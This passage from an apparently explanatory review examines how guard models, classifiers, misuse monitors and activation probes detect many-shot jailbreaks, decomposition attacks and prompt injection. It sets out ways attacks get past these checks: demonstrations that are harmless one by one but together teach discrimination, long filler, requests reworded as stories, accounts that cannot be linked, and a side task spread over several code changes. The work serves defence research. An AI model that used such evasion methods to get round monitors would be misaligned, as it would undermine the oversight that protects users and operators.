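They then split each prompt into segments of 64 to 512 words and flagged the prompt if the guard model flagged any segment. This is close to an example-level filter, although a segment can start or end partway through a demonstration. They tested this method on 320 many-shot prompts that averaged about 26,000 words and contained openly harmful demonstrations.

| Guard model | Caught when checking the whole prompt | Caught when checking segments |
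|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75% | 100% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 76% | 100% |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 81% | 100% |
| PolyGuard | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict) | 100% | 100% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 11% | 100% |

The multiplication at the start of this section predicts these perfect scores, because the guard model has to recognise only one of dozens of openly harmful segments to catch the attack.

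On 88% of whole prompts, YuFeng-XGuard didn't produce a usable verdict, because the demonstrations led it to write something other than a classification. A guard model is itself a language model, so it can pick up a task from the text it is supposed to check. The other models averaged 86% on whole prompts, so they did fairly well even without splitting. Surrounding harmless text can't easily explain the attacks they missed, since the demonstrations in these prompts were harmful too.

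The test set contained only attacks, so a filter that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. Guard models also flagged harmless prompts in the Wikipedia experiment. For prompts of 32,768 words, the six models' average false positive rates were as follows.

| Words per segment | Segments | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 64 | 35% |
| 256 | 128 | 45% |
| 128 | 256 | 58% |
| 64 | 512 | 75% |

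With 256-word segments, the false positive rate was 14% for prompts that fitted into one segment and 45% for prompts of 128 segments. If mistakes were independent, each extra segment would have about a 0.4% chance of causing a false positive. Before building the prompts, Chen, Wu and Hu removed any Wikipedia passage that a group of guard models flagged, so the chance may be higher for ordinary traffic.

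Choosing the segment length according to the length of the prompt reduced the computation needed, but raised the false positive rate across all lengths from 17% to 29%. None of the harmless prompts was a long list of ordinary demonstrations, so the false positive rate is still unknown for the users whose prompts are most likely to resemble a many-shot attack.

Checking small pieces of a prompt can work better against openly harmful demonstrations than giving a guard model the whole prompt. But splitting the prompt would remove the evidence of a distributed pattern. A defender worried about both kinds of attack would have to check the pieces and the whole prompt, and accept the false alarms from both checks.

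### The untested case

No published study appears to have tested these filters on demonstrations that are each harmless but together set a harmful task. The many-shot tests of perplexity filters and guard models used openly harmful demonstrations, and the audit by Pratap and colleagues used other kinds of attack.

In the closest experiment, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, 2024) found that correctly labelled demonstrations with a shared cue can make a model misclassify later inputs, and that a filter for out-of-place words doesn't reliably prevent this. Checking each label would find nothing wrong, so the result supports the idea that a model can learn an unwanted rule from individually correct examples. But the models only mislabelled film reviews, online posts and news stories, and weren't asked to do anything that safety training teaches them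 to refuse.

Davies and colleagues showed that screening fine-tuning examples one at a time can fail even when every example is harmless by itself. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so their result doesn't establish that the same is true of demonstrations in a prompt.

The case with marks A and B proves that an example-level filter can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often real attacks would have this form. Some harmful tasks, such as giving instructions for making a weapon, may be impossible to teach with harmless examples alone. Discrimination could more plausibly be taught this way, because the harm lies in how decisions compare with each other. For such tasks, the argument against example-level filters is strong, but nobody has measured how well current models would learn them or how often current filters would miss them.

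## What does a detector gain by reading the whole context?

A context-level detector could in principle find the age discrimination in the job prompt. Most evidence on whether real detectors do anything like this comes from long conversations rather than long lists of demonstrations. The best-documented case is a series of classifiers that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models.

### Checking the prompt, the reply or both

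Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a system with an input classifier that scored the whole prompt and an output classifier that scored only the reply. The output classifier updated its score after every token and stopped the reply if the score got too high. Both were language models that Anthropic fine-tuned on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"). The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

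The input classifier already read the whole context, but not the reply, and the output classifier read only the reply. If a model answers "yes" to a question about psychopathic traits, or "reject" to a job application, an output classifier receives only that one word, which is harmless by itself.

An output classifier works much better when the reply has to contain something openly harmful. Weapons instructions still have to appear in the reply however many demonstrations an attacker uses to get them, and the demonstrations can't influence a classifier that never processes them. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot attacks among those that the output classifier mitigates. They also paid outsiders to attack an early version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none of the successful attacks were many-shot. However, that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, which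 covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and reduced the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%.

Both classifiers reduced the attack success rate. On a sample of prompts from the paid attackers, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that checking the prompt and the reply separately could still fail when harmful information was spread across harmless segments, or when the reply made sense only alongside its prompt.

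### Scoring the reply together with the prompt

Anthropic replaced both of the older checks with an exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt, as an input classifier does, then keeps scoring the reply together with the prompt while the model writes. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the existing input classifier also worked as one.

The table compares the old design with the exchange classifier and two successors that use less compute. An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

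| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the older system of separate checks. Attackers found four ways to get the older system to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. They found only one way to do this with the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

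These vulnerability counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer by chance about one time in five. Together, the three systems that score replies in context had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is stronger evidence of an improvement.

It is less clear that context caused the improvement. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, so its greater capability could explain some of the improvement. The protected models differed too. The separate checks protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the cascade protected Claude Opus 4, and the final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A cleaner test would run the same classifier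 on the same replies with and without their prompts.

### Making the check cheap enough

Running a capable classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the next system used a cascade. A cheap first classifier scores everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p, then

average cost = c₁ + p c₂

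In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used on average about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. With newer models and more efficient software, total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

A cascade can catch only what its first stage passes on. If a lightweight first classifier flags dangerous chemistry but not a pattern across forty job decisions, the better second classifier never receives the job prompt, even though it might have caught the pattern. Anthropic set its first-stage threshold so that the vast majority of examples from its own attack data would pass to the second stage. A defender worried about distributed patterns would need examples of them to set the threshold the same way.

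The final system first screens traffic with a probe on the protected model's activations. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combined the probe's score with an external classifier's. The system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability, but none of their attacks answered all eight questions in enough detail.

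The final system's 0.05% refusal rate is well below the 0.38% from 2025. But in the newer measurements, the separate checks refused only 0.073% and the exchange classifier 0.038%. The final system uses much less compute than the exchange classifier, but it doesn't refuse less.

All four systems targeted weapons information, and none of these results measures performance on many-shot prompts separately. A classifier trained on a constitution about weapons is also not trained to flag discrimination, even if it can detect the pattern. Access to the whole context helps only if the developer has also specified which kinds of harm the classifier should flag.

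### Tasks split across many requests

A decomposition attack more closely resembles a distributed pattern, because someone splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless and then combines the answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors recognise such requests in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, using questions about biology and computer security. The harmless requests used for comparison came from related questions that models readily answer.

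Performance is measured by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random harmful item a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When scoring one request at a time, Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on split tasks and 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks. Fine-tuning it on examples of the attacks raised these to 0.76 and 0.89.

They then tried to classify users instead of single requests. The simplest method gave a detector each user's most recent requests, but an attacker could push suspicious requests out of that set by adding harmless ones. Their alternative scored every request separately, then gave the 30 most suspicious to a classifier together. This raised the fine-tuned Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a much larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Harmless filler still caused many false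 alarms.

The larger model made better use of the same buffer, so access to the context wasn't enough on its own. Its gain doesn't show that it compared the requests, because a detector that only adds up thirty weak pieces of evidence about a user would also do better than one that sees a single piece.

The buffer also relies on scoring each item separately to decide what to keep. In the job prompt, a rejection looks much the same whether or not the employer is fair, so the 30 highest-scoring items would be close to a random selection. A buffer works best when each part of a harmful task is at least slightly suspicious.

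### A monitor's question matters as much as its context

In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor for split tasks. After each new message from the user or a tool, a language model gets the messages so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested versions of this monitor alongside other monitors.

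Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. In some, the user splits a harmful task into 3 to 13 requests. Others involve prompt injection, in which a tool's output contains a harmful instruction that the agent follows as though the user had given it. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts and ones in which the agent refuses.

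Pramod and colleagues measured how many harmful transcripts each monitor caught with a false positive rate of at most 10%. They also measured how often a monitor's first flag came at a useful time, between when the agent first committed to something harmful and when it completed the overall goal. The table shows results when the monitor was Gemma 4, an open model from Google.

| What the monitor gets and judges | Split tasks caught | Split tasks flagged at a useful time | Injections caught |
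|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's latest message, judging its action | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Quotes that another model call selects from the conversation | 93% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| User and tool messages so far (simplest version of the 2025 monitor) | 94% | 14% | No usable threshold |

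For split tasks, giving the monitor the whole conversation reduced misses from 22% to 6%, even when it still judged only the latest action. This is the clearest gain from context in the agent experiments. The monitor that saw only a single message did better than one might expect, perhaps because the agent had processed the whole conversation before writing that message, so the agent's description of what it was about to do could reveal some of the earlier context.

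More context didn't help a monitor that was judging the wrong thing. On injections, the monitor that judged all the tasks together had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the one that read the same conversation but judged the agent's action had an AUC of 0.985. This is plausibly because the harmless transcripts contained the same injected instructions and differed from the harmful ones only in whether the agent followed them.

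Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The monitors also reacted to requests that the agent didn't carry out. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions flagged 28–48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

These results probably overstate how well the monitors would catch real attackers, because a single model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, and nobody adapted the attacks to the monitors. A false positive rate of 10% would be far too high for a busy service. Pramod and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which an agent spread a hidden side task over several code changes. Monitors that just got more of the history missed it, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

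### What comparing turns adds

None of these experiments separates comparing messages from adding up suspicion about each one. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, come closer. They built a detector with two levels:

1. A small language model converts each turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, into a summary vector without using any other turn.
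2. A second transformer uses attention to compare the summaries. It can also draw on the individual tokens in every turn, and it produces one score for the conversation.

The specialised detector was trained on 98,626 conversations and tested on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a detector for comparison, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. The comparison favours the specialised detector, because its training data covered many of the attack strategies used in the test.

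Tests of simpler versions are more informative for distributed patterns. In one version, Hu and colleagues replaced the second level with an average of the summary vectors, followed by a linear classifier. With T turns, summaries s₁ to s_T, weights w and a constant b, its score is

w·(s₁ + … + s_T)/T + b = [(w·s₁ + b) + … + (w·s_T + b)]/T

The right-hand side averages a separate score for each turn, so this version uses the whole conversation but never compares two turns. No threshold on such an average could solve the case with marks A and B, because a mixed pair always scores between the two matching pairs.

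| Second level of the detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the turn summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Attention to individual tokens only | 78.3% | 3.0% |
| Attention between turn summaries only | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Both kinds of attention | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Letting the turn summaries interact raised detection by 15 percentage points over averaging them, with a similar false positive rate. This is the best evidence that a detector can gain from relations between parts of a text as well as from having more text. It isn't proof, because the second level also has more parameters than an average and is given the order of the turns. Many of the test conversations also contained at least one openly harmful turn, so detecting them didn't require finding a pattern that existed only across turns.

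### From turns to demonstrations

A detector can read all the demonstrations in a single prompt together. Monitors struggle when an attacker instead spreads requests over accounts that the service can't connect, as Sun, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026). The demonstrations also arrive before the model replies, so the detector can examine all of them in time to prevent any harm.

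The signs that these detectors learn to look for may not carry over to few-shot demonstrations, though. Many multi-turn attacks start harmlessly and escalate. Hu and colleagues found that their detector gave more attention to later turns, especially the user's, in jailbreaks than in harmless conversations. Demonstrations needn't escalate. The forty job decisions would show the same discrimination in any order, so a detector trained to notice escalation would have no escalation to detect.

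The parts of a split task also tend to combine into a goal that a language model can name, such as stealing passwords, whereas discrimination in the job prompt is a statistical pattern. To find it, a detector has to identify which applicants are equally qualified and compare how often the employer rejects older and younger ones. A monitor that is good at inferring a goal from seven requests might still be poor at this.

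In a real conversation, the model wrote the assistant's earlier messages, but in a many-shot prompt the attacker may have invented them. A monitor that judges the assistant's actions could flag invented harmful answers, which would help against the original many-shot attack. But if the demonstrations are all inside one user message, the assistant's only action is its final reply. In the job prompt, the monitor would have to connect "reject" with an unstated rule.

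Input size limits also restrict how much of the context a detector reads. Hu and colleagues' detector keeps the most recent 24 turns and at most 256 tokens from each. If a many-shot prompt contains 256 demonstrations as user and assistant turns, the detector gets at most the last 12. If they are all in one user message, it gets 256 tokens, which is less than one average demonstration from Anil and colleagues' main test.

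Extending the two-level design to demonstrations could reduce the computation needed. Comparing every pair of tokens in a 70,000-token prompt takes nearly 5 billion comparisons per layer, whereas comparing 256 demonstration summaries takes about 65,000, plus any computation needed to access individual tokens. But the summaries would have to preserve the details that form the pattern, and a model trained to summarise signs of a jailbreak might discard a detail such as an applicant's age.

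### Longer prompts, weaker detectors

Filler other than Wikipedia passages also weakens guard models. When Chen, Wu and Hu increased the input length from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful texts that six guard models caught fell from 69% to 27% with real chat conversations as filler, from 84% to 49% with computer code, and from 72% to 39% with Chinese text.

Detection also fell with length on the many-shot prompts, which had no harmless filler. The same models caught 93% of prompts of about 4,000 words but only 39% in the longest group, which went up to 58,000 words. Some of these prompts may have been too long for the guard models to handle well, so a guard model that accepts the whole context may not use all of it effectively.

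Even a little extra text can change a detector's verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests, as a system that looks up documents before answering might do. The five models tested as guards changed their verdicts on about 11% of the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guards judged replies instead, about 8% of verdicts changed. A single passage was enough to cause much of this effect, so length isn't the only problem.

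Besides splitting the prompt, Chen, Wu and Hu tried a remedy that keeps it whole. They identified the attention heads that focus most on harmful text and made these heads more selective by dividing the scores that determine their attention weights by a number τ below 1. For example, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 normally split their share of the attention 73% to 27%. With τ = 0.5, the scores become 4 and 2, and the split becomes 88% to 12%.

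When applied only where it had helped on earlier test data, this method raised the average detection of many-shot prompts from 74% to 80%, a much smaller gain than splitting gave. It also raised the false positive rate on the Wikipedia benchmark from 17% to 22%, a smaller rise than with splitting. The method takes less compute than splitting, but it strengthens attention to passages that already stand out as harmful, and the job prompt has no such passages.

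### False alarms on ordinary demonstrations

A guard model that scores each prompt whole doesn't necessarily raise more false alarms on long prompts than on short ones. Across all 15 configurations that Chen, Wu and Hu tested, the average false positive rate was about 13% for the shortest texts and 12% for the longest. But the models varied widely. On the longest texts, one model flagged nothing, harmful or harmless, while another was wrong on 46% of the harmless ones, mostly because it failed to produce a usable verdict.

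These figures come from texts with Wikipedia filler. No published study appears to measure how often context-level detectors flag ordinary few-shot or many-shot prompts, such as lists of translations or labelled customer complaints. Of the four versions Hu and colleagues tested, the one with attention only between turn summaries had the highest false positive rate. They attribute this to harmless instructional conversations whose structure resembled an attack. Long lists of demonstrations are even more regular in structure, so they may also trigger false positives.

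Anthropic's figure of 0.05% is an average over all traffic, so the refusal rate could be much higher for some groups of users. If 1% of prompts contain long lists of demonstrations, for example, the system could refuse one in twenty of those and nothing else, and its overall refusal rate would still be 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues did find that their classifiers' false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

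A detector that really did search for distributed patterns would face a further problem, because the more patterns it looks for, the more it will find by chance. Suppose it tests the job decisions for bias on 100 characteristics, such as age, postcode and gaps in employment, and each test has a false positive rate of 1%. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a fair employer's decisions is

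1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

A detector can use stricter tests if the prompt contains enough demonstrations. A fair employer would reject 20 out of 20 well-qualified older applicants so rarely that even 100 such tests would seldom raise a false alarm. But five rejections out of five would happen by chance about one time in 32. With so few demonstrations, a detector can't reliably distinguish a discriminatory rule from chance, even if it uses the whole context.

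## Can a model's activations reveal a pattern spread across the context?

A text-based detector has to process the whole prompt again, even though the protected model has already processed it. Attention gives the last token of the job prompt access to all forty decisions, so a probe on that token's activations could detect a pattern across the whole prompt with almost no extra computation.

If the model follows the pattern, the last token's activations must contain some trace of it, because the model computes its answer from them. But that trace may only be a stronger leaning towards "reject", which a fair employer's decisions would also produce for a weak applicant. A useful probe needs activations that show why the model leans that way.

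*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that the information reaching the last token is also compressed and filtered. Combining activations from many tokens can therefore recover information that no single token retains. Experimental results are mixed on how much this matters. For detecting jailbreaks and injected instructions, *SALLIE* (2026) found that the last token's activations worked better than an average over all tokens in three of four settings.

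In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probe that read only the last token did consistently badly on real conversations, and the three best probes all combined scores from every token. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

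Each token's activations depend on everything before it, so combining token scores differs from adding up the scores of an example-level filter. At the twentieth rejection in the job prompt, the model could in principle represent "yet another well-qualified older applicant turned down".

### Five ways to combine token scores

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs at Google DeepMind. The simplest gives the token at position j a score sⱼ = w·xⱼ, where xⱼ is the token's activations at one layer and w is a list of learned weights. A mean probe averages these scores over all n tokens:

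score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

A moving-average probe gives more weight to recent tokens. It starts from E₀ = 0, updates the average at every token, and uses the highest value it reaches:

Eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)Eⱼ₋₁

score = the largest Eⱼ

With α = 0.5, the latest token supplies half of the average, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which gives a new vector yⱼ. The probe has several heads, each with a vector q that sets a token's weight and a vector v that sets its score:

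aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)

head score = (a₁ v·y₁ + … + aₙ v·yₙ)/(a₁ + … + aₙ)

The probe's score is the sum over its heads. MultiMax keeps the heads but drops the weights, so each head contributes only its highest-scoring token:

score = (largest v₁·yⱼ) + (largest v₂·yⱼ) + …

The rolling-window probe is a compromise. It computes the attention-weighted average inside every run of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest:

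window score at t = (aₜ₋₉ v·yₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ v·yₜ)/(aₜ₋₉ + … + aₜ)

### What a mean misses and what a maximum misses

Suppose a probe gives a score of +5 to ten neighbouring tokens that describe something dangerous, and −1 to the other 10,000 tokens in the prompt. The mean is

(10 × 5 − 10,000 × 1)/10,010 ≈ −0.994

The ten dangerous tokens barely change the mean, which would be −1 if they were harmless too. They raise the maximum from −1 to 5. The moving average reaches 4.99 by the tenth dangerous token, and the mean over a ten-token window reaches 5.

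Now suppose instead that a harmful pattern adds 0.05 to every score. In harmless prompts, the 10,000 scores vary independently around zero on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of their mean is 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the pattern raises the mean by five standard deviations. The maximum also rises by 0.05, but it typically varies by about 0.3 from one prompt to the next. If both probes have a false positive rate of 1%, the mean catches more than 99% of the harmful prompts and the maximum catches about 1.3%.

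A probe built to find a short harmful passage can therefore be almost useless against a diffuse pattern, and the reverse is also true.

Averaging works less well on real token scores, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. If 10,000 tokens carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the same pattern raises the mean by half of the mean's standard deviation, and the mean catches only about 3% of the harmful prompts. Differences in topic and format between prompts could also easily shift every score in a prompt by more than 0.05, and averaging over a longer prompt doesn't remove that shift.

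The maximum might do better than this if the model gathers the scattered evidence of a harmful pattern at one token, as it does when it forms a task vector.

Results on real data also depend on where the evidence is. Made-up facts may involve only a few tokens, and *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that taking a maximum detected them better than averaging in all twelve tests. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, averaging was generally better, but the maximum came close on a set of medical dialogues where particular words may have been decisive.

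Taking the maximum over all tokens can also fail because of how the probe was trained. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), switching from the last token to this maximum made probes worse in all six comparisons. Those probes had been trained only on last tokens, so the result shows that their weights didn't transfer to other positions.

### Long prompts in the Gemini study

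Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. To test the probes on long prompts, they put a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

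| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99% | 0.5% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention | 88% | 0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0% | 82% |
| Rolling window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean failed just as the invented example predicts. The attention probe failed too, even though it can give some tokens far more weight than others. Suppose ten harmful tokens each get 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Among 900,000 ordinary tokens, they still make up only about 1% of the total. (Kramár and colleagues say at one point that the attention probe raises too many alarms on long prompts, but their own figures show that it raised none and missed most of the attacks.)

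Probes that use a maximum have the opposite problem, because every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The rolling window reduces this risk by requiring a high average over ten tokens, and it performed nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts.

All the long attacks contained a single harmful request surrounded by harmless code, so the table measures how well a detector finds a short passage. Kramár and colleagues say their probes should withstand many-shot attacks, but they don't report a separate result for them.

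Their closest test to a distributed pattern uses conversations that start harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these and flagged 11% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. The mean probe missed 63% of the malicious conversations. These conversations end in openly malicious requests, so a short passage could be enough to identify them, and the mean probe's result doesn't necessarily count against averaging as a way to find diffuse evidence.

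The researchers also combined a probe with a language model. The probe passes prompts that score below one threshold, flags those that score above a higher one, and leaves the rest to the language model. The best combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. As with Anthropic's cascade, though, the second stage would never receive a prompt containing a diffuse pattern if the first stage scored it as harmless.

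Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. When a language model rewrote harmful requests as stories, the rolling-window probe missed 42% of them, while Flash missed 21%.

### Learning from text that turns harmful later

Cunningham and colleagues faced a different problem when training the probe for Anthropic's final system. The probe had to give a score after every token while the model was replying, but each training exchange had only one label. A harmful exchange might begin with a thousand harmless tokens, and the data didn't mark where the harm started.

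They made two changes to the usual training. The first was to average the probe's score over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)/16

Here zₜ is the probe's raw score at token t. With the window, a single odd token can't make the probe classify a whole exchange as harmful. In practice, a moving average replaces the window because it needs less memory.

The second change was to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Instead of counting every token equally, they weighted the error at token t by

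wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ)/[sum of exp(z̄ₖ/τ) over all tokens k]

where τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. They used τ = 1.

This helps, for example, when two exchanges begin with the same harmless text but only one turns harmful. The shared beginning is labelled harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, so ordinary training pushes the probe towards giving it a 50% probability of harm. With the new weights, tokens that already score as harmless hardly count. If 1,000 tokens in the beginning score −4 and 100 harmful tokens score +4, the beginning gets only 0.3% of the total weight. The probe can then correctly treat the beginning as harmless, even in the exchange labelled harmful.

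The weights also penalize false alarms. If a few tokens in a harmless exchange get high scores, those tokens dominate the loss, and training pushes their scores down. This matches deployment, where one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges concerning weapons. Each change reduced the attack success rate, and both together reduced it most. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and results were worse with fewer layers. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made fairly different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

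This method could suit the job prompt because no single decision there is harmful until others have established the pattern. The probe isn't limited to context within its 16-token window, since the activations in the window can carry information from much earlier. If the model came to represent the discrimination after twenty decisions, the score could rise at that point and stay high.

However, this would work only if the model represented the pattern in a form the probe could use. The test also truncated exchanges to 20,000 tokens, enough for only about 58 demonstrations of the average length in Anil and colleagues' main test, so it couldn't have included their longest attacks in full.

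### Harm or format?

A probe learns whatever best separates the two sets of examples in its training data. If every harmful example is a long list of demonstrations and every harmless one is a short chat, a probe can score perfectly by detecting lists, but it would then also flag harmless lists, such as a list of translations.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that a probe can seem to detect a kind of reasoning when it is detecting the format of the task. They probed Qwen3-14B on 750 questions that called for three kinds of reasoning, with each kind taken from a different dataset. The probe identified the kind of reasoning 100% of the time. When they removed the information in the activations that could be predicted from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the reply, accuracy fell to 33.5%, which is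 about chance.

They conclude that the probe detected only format. But each dataset corresponded to exactly one kind of reasoning, so removing information about the dataset also removed any information about the reasoning. The experiment shows that a perfect score can't establish whether the probe detected format or reasoning, but not that the activations contain nothing about reasoning.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the format while keeping the type of prompt fixed. Its probe was meant to distinguish test questions from ordinary use, but when the researchers rewrote ordinary prompts in the layout of a test, it classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training on examples that appeared in both formats largely fixed this, so the activations did contain information that separates tests from ordinary use.

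Probes for harmful requests have the same weakness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models and got at least 98% accuracy on requests from the same datasets as the training examples. On harmful requests from two other datasets, the probes detected only 0% to 43%.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On two of the datasets, the probes still flagged 64–79% of these harmless requests. They flagged only 0–17% after a language model reworded the requests, so the phrasing explained most of the false alarms.

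### The same topic with a different purpose

In *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), the harmless examples are much closer to the harmful ones. Schwarz built 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For example, one might ask for help adapting malicious software for an attack, and the other for help analysing the software after an attack.

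Schwarz trained probes for five models on ordinary sets of harmful and harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the pairs. On the main set of 70 pairs, AUC fell from at least 0.996 to between 0.70 and 0.86. At their original thresholds, the probes blocked 94–100% of the harmful requests but also 69–99% of the harmless ones. At the same thresholds, they blocked at most 1.2% of a standard set of harmless requests that look dangerous, so a defender who had tested only on that set would have expected very few false alarms.

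Other kinds of probe, trained on the same data, blocked fewer harmless requests (at most 21%) but also caught fewer harmful ones (20–67%).

When Schwarz trained probes on some of the matched pairs and tested them on others, AUC rose sharply, to between 0.98 and 0.995 in the three models tested this way. But a classifier that used only short runs of words reached about 0.955 with the same training, and adding activation-based predictions to those of text-only classifiers brought no measurable improvement. The better probes may therefore have learned the wording of the pairs as well as their purpose.

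These were short, single requests, and the main probes used at most the first 64 tokens of each. The finding about training data still matters for distributed patterns, because a fair employer's decisions and a discriminatory employer's can share the same format, words and even applicants. A probe for discrimination would need training pairs of prompts that differ only in the pattern, since it could otherwise learn to detect a simpler difference.

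### Comparing one part of a prompt with another

Even matched examples may not be enough if the model doesn't compare the relevant parts of the prompt. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) studied detectors that are supposed to check whether a case breaks a written rule. In one example, the rule required a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company kept it for 400. A detector correctly flagged the violation, but it still flagged the case when the researchers replaced the rule with an unrelated one or removed it.

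Every guard model and activation probe tested showed this "rule blindness". Some guard models never receive the rule, so their failure is unsurprising. Another received the rule and correctly cited the relevant clause 91–95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the clause was swapped for one that allowed the behaviour.

Their strictest test crossed two rules with two scenarios, so that only the combination of rule and scenario predicted the right verdict, as in the case with marks A and B. None of the fast detectors they tested solved it, but a language model reasoning step by step did.

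A little algebra shows why this is hard for a linear probe. Suppose the last token's activations are just the sum of a part for the rule, r₁ or r₂, and a part for the scenario, s₁ or s₂. If the violations are rule 1 with scenario 1 and rule 2 with scenario 2, their average is

(r₁ + s₁ + r₂ + s₂)/2

The two permitted combinations have exactly the same average:

(r₁ + s₂ + r₂ + s₁)/2

A linear probe can separate the violations from the permitted cases only if the model has already compared the rule with the scenario and represented the result. Otherwise, the probe must give both groups the same average score, so no threshold can separate them.

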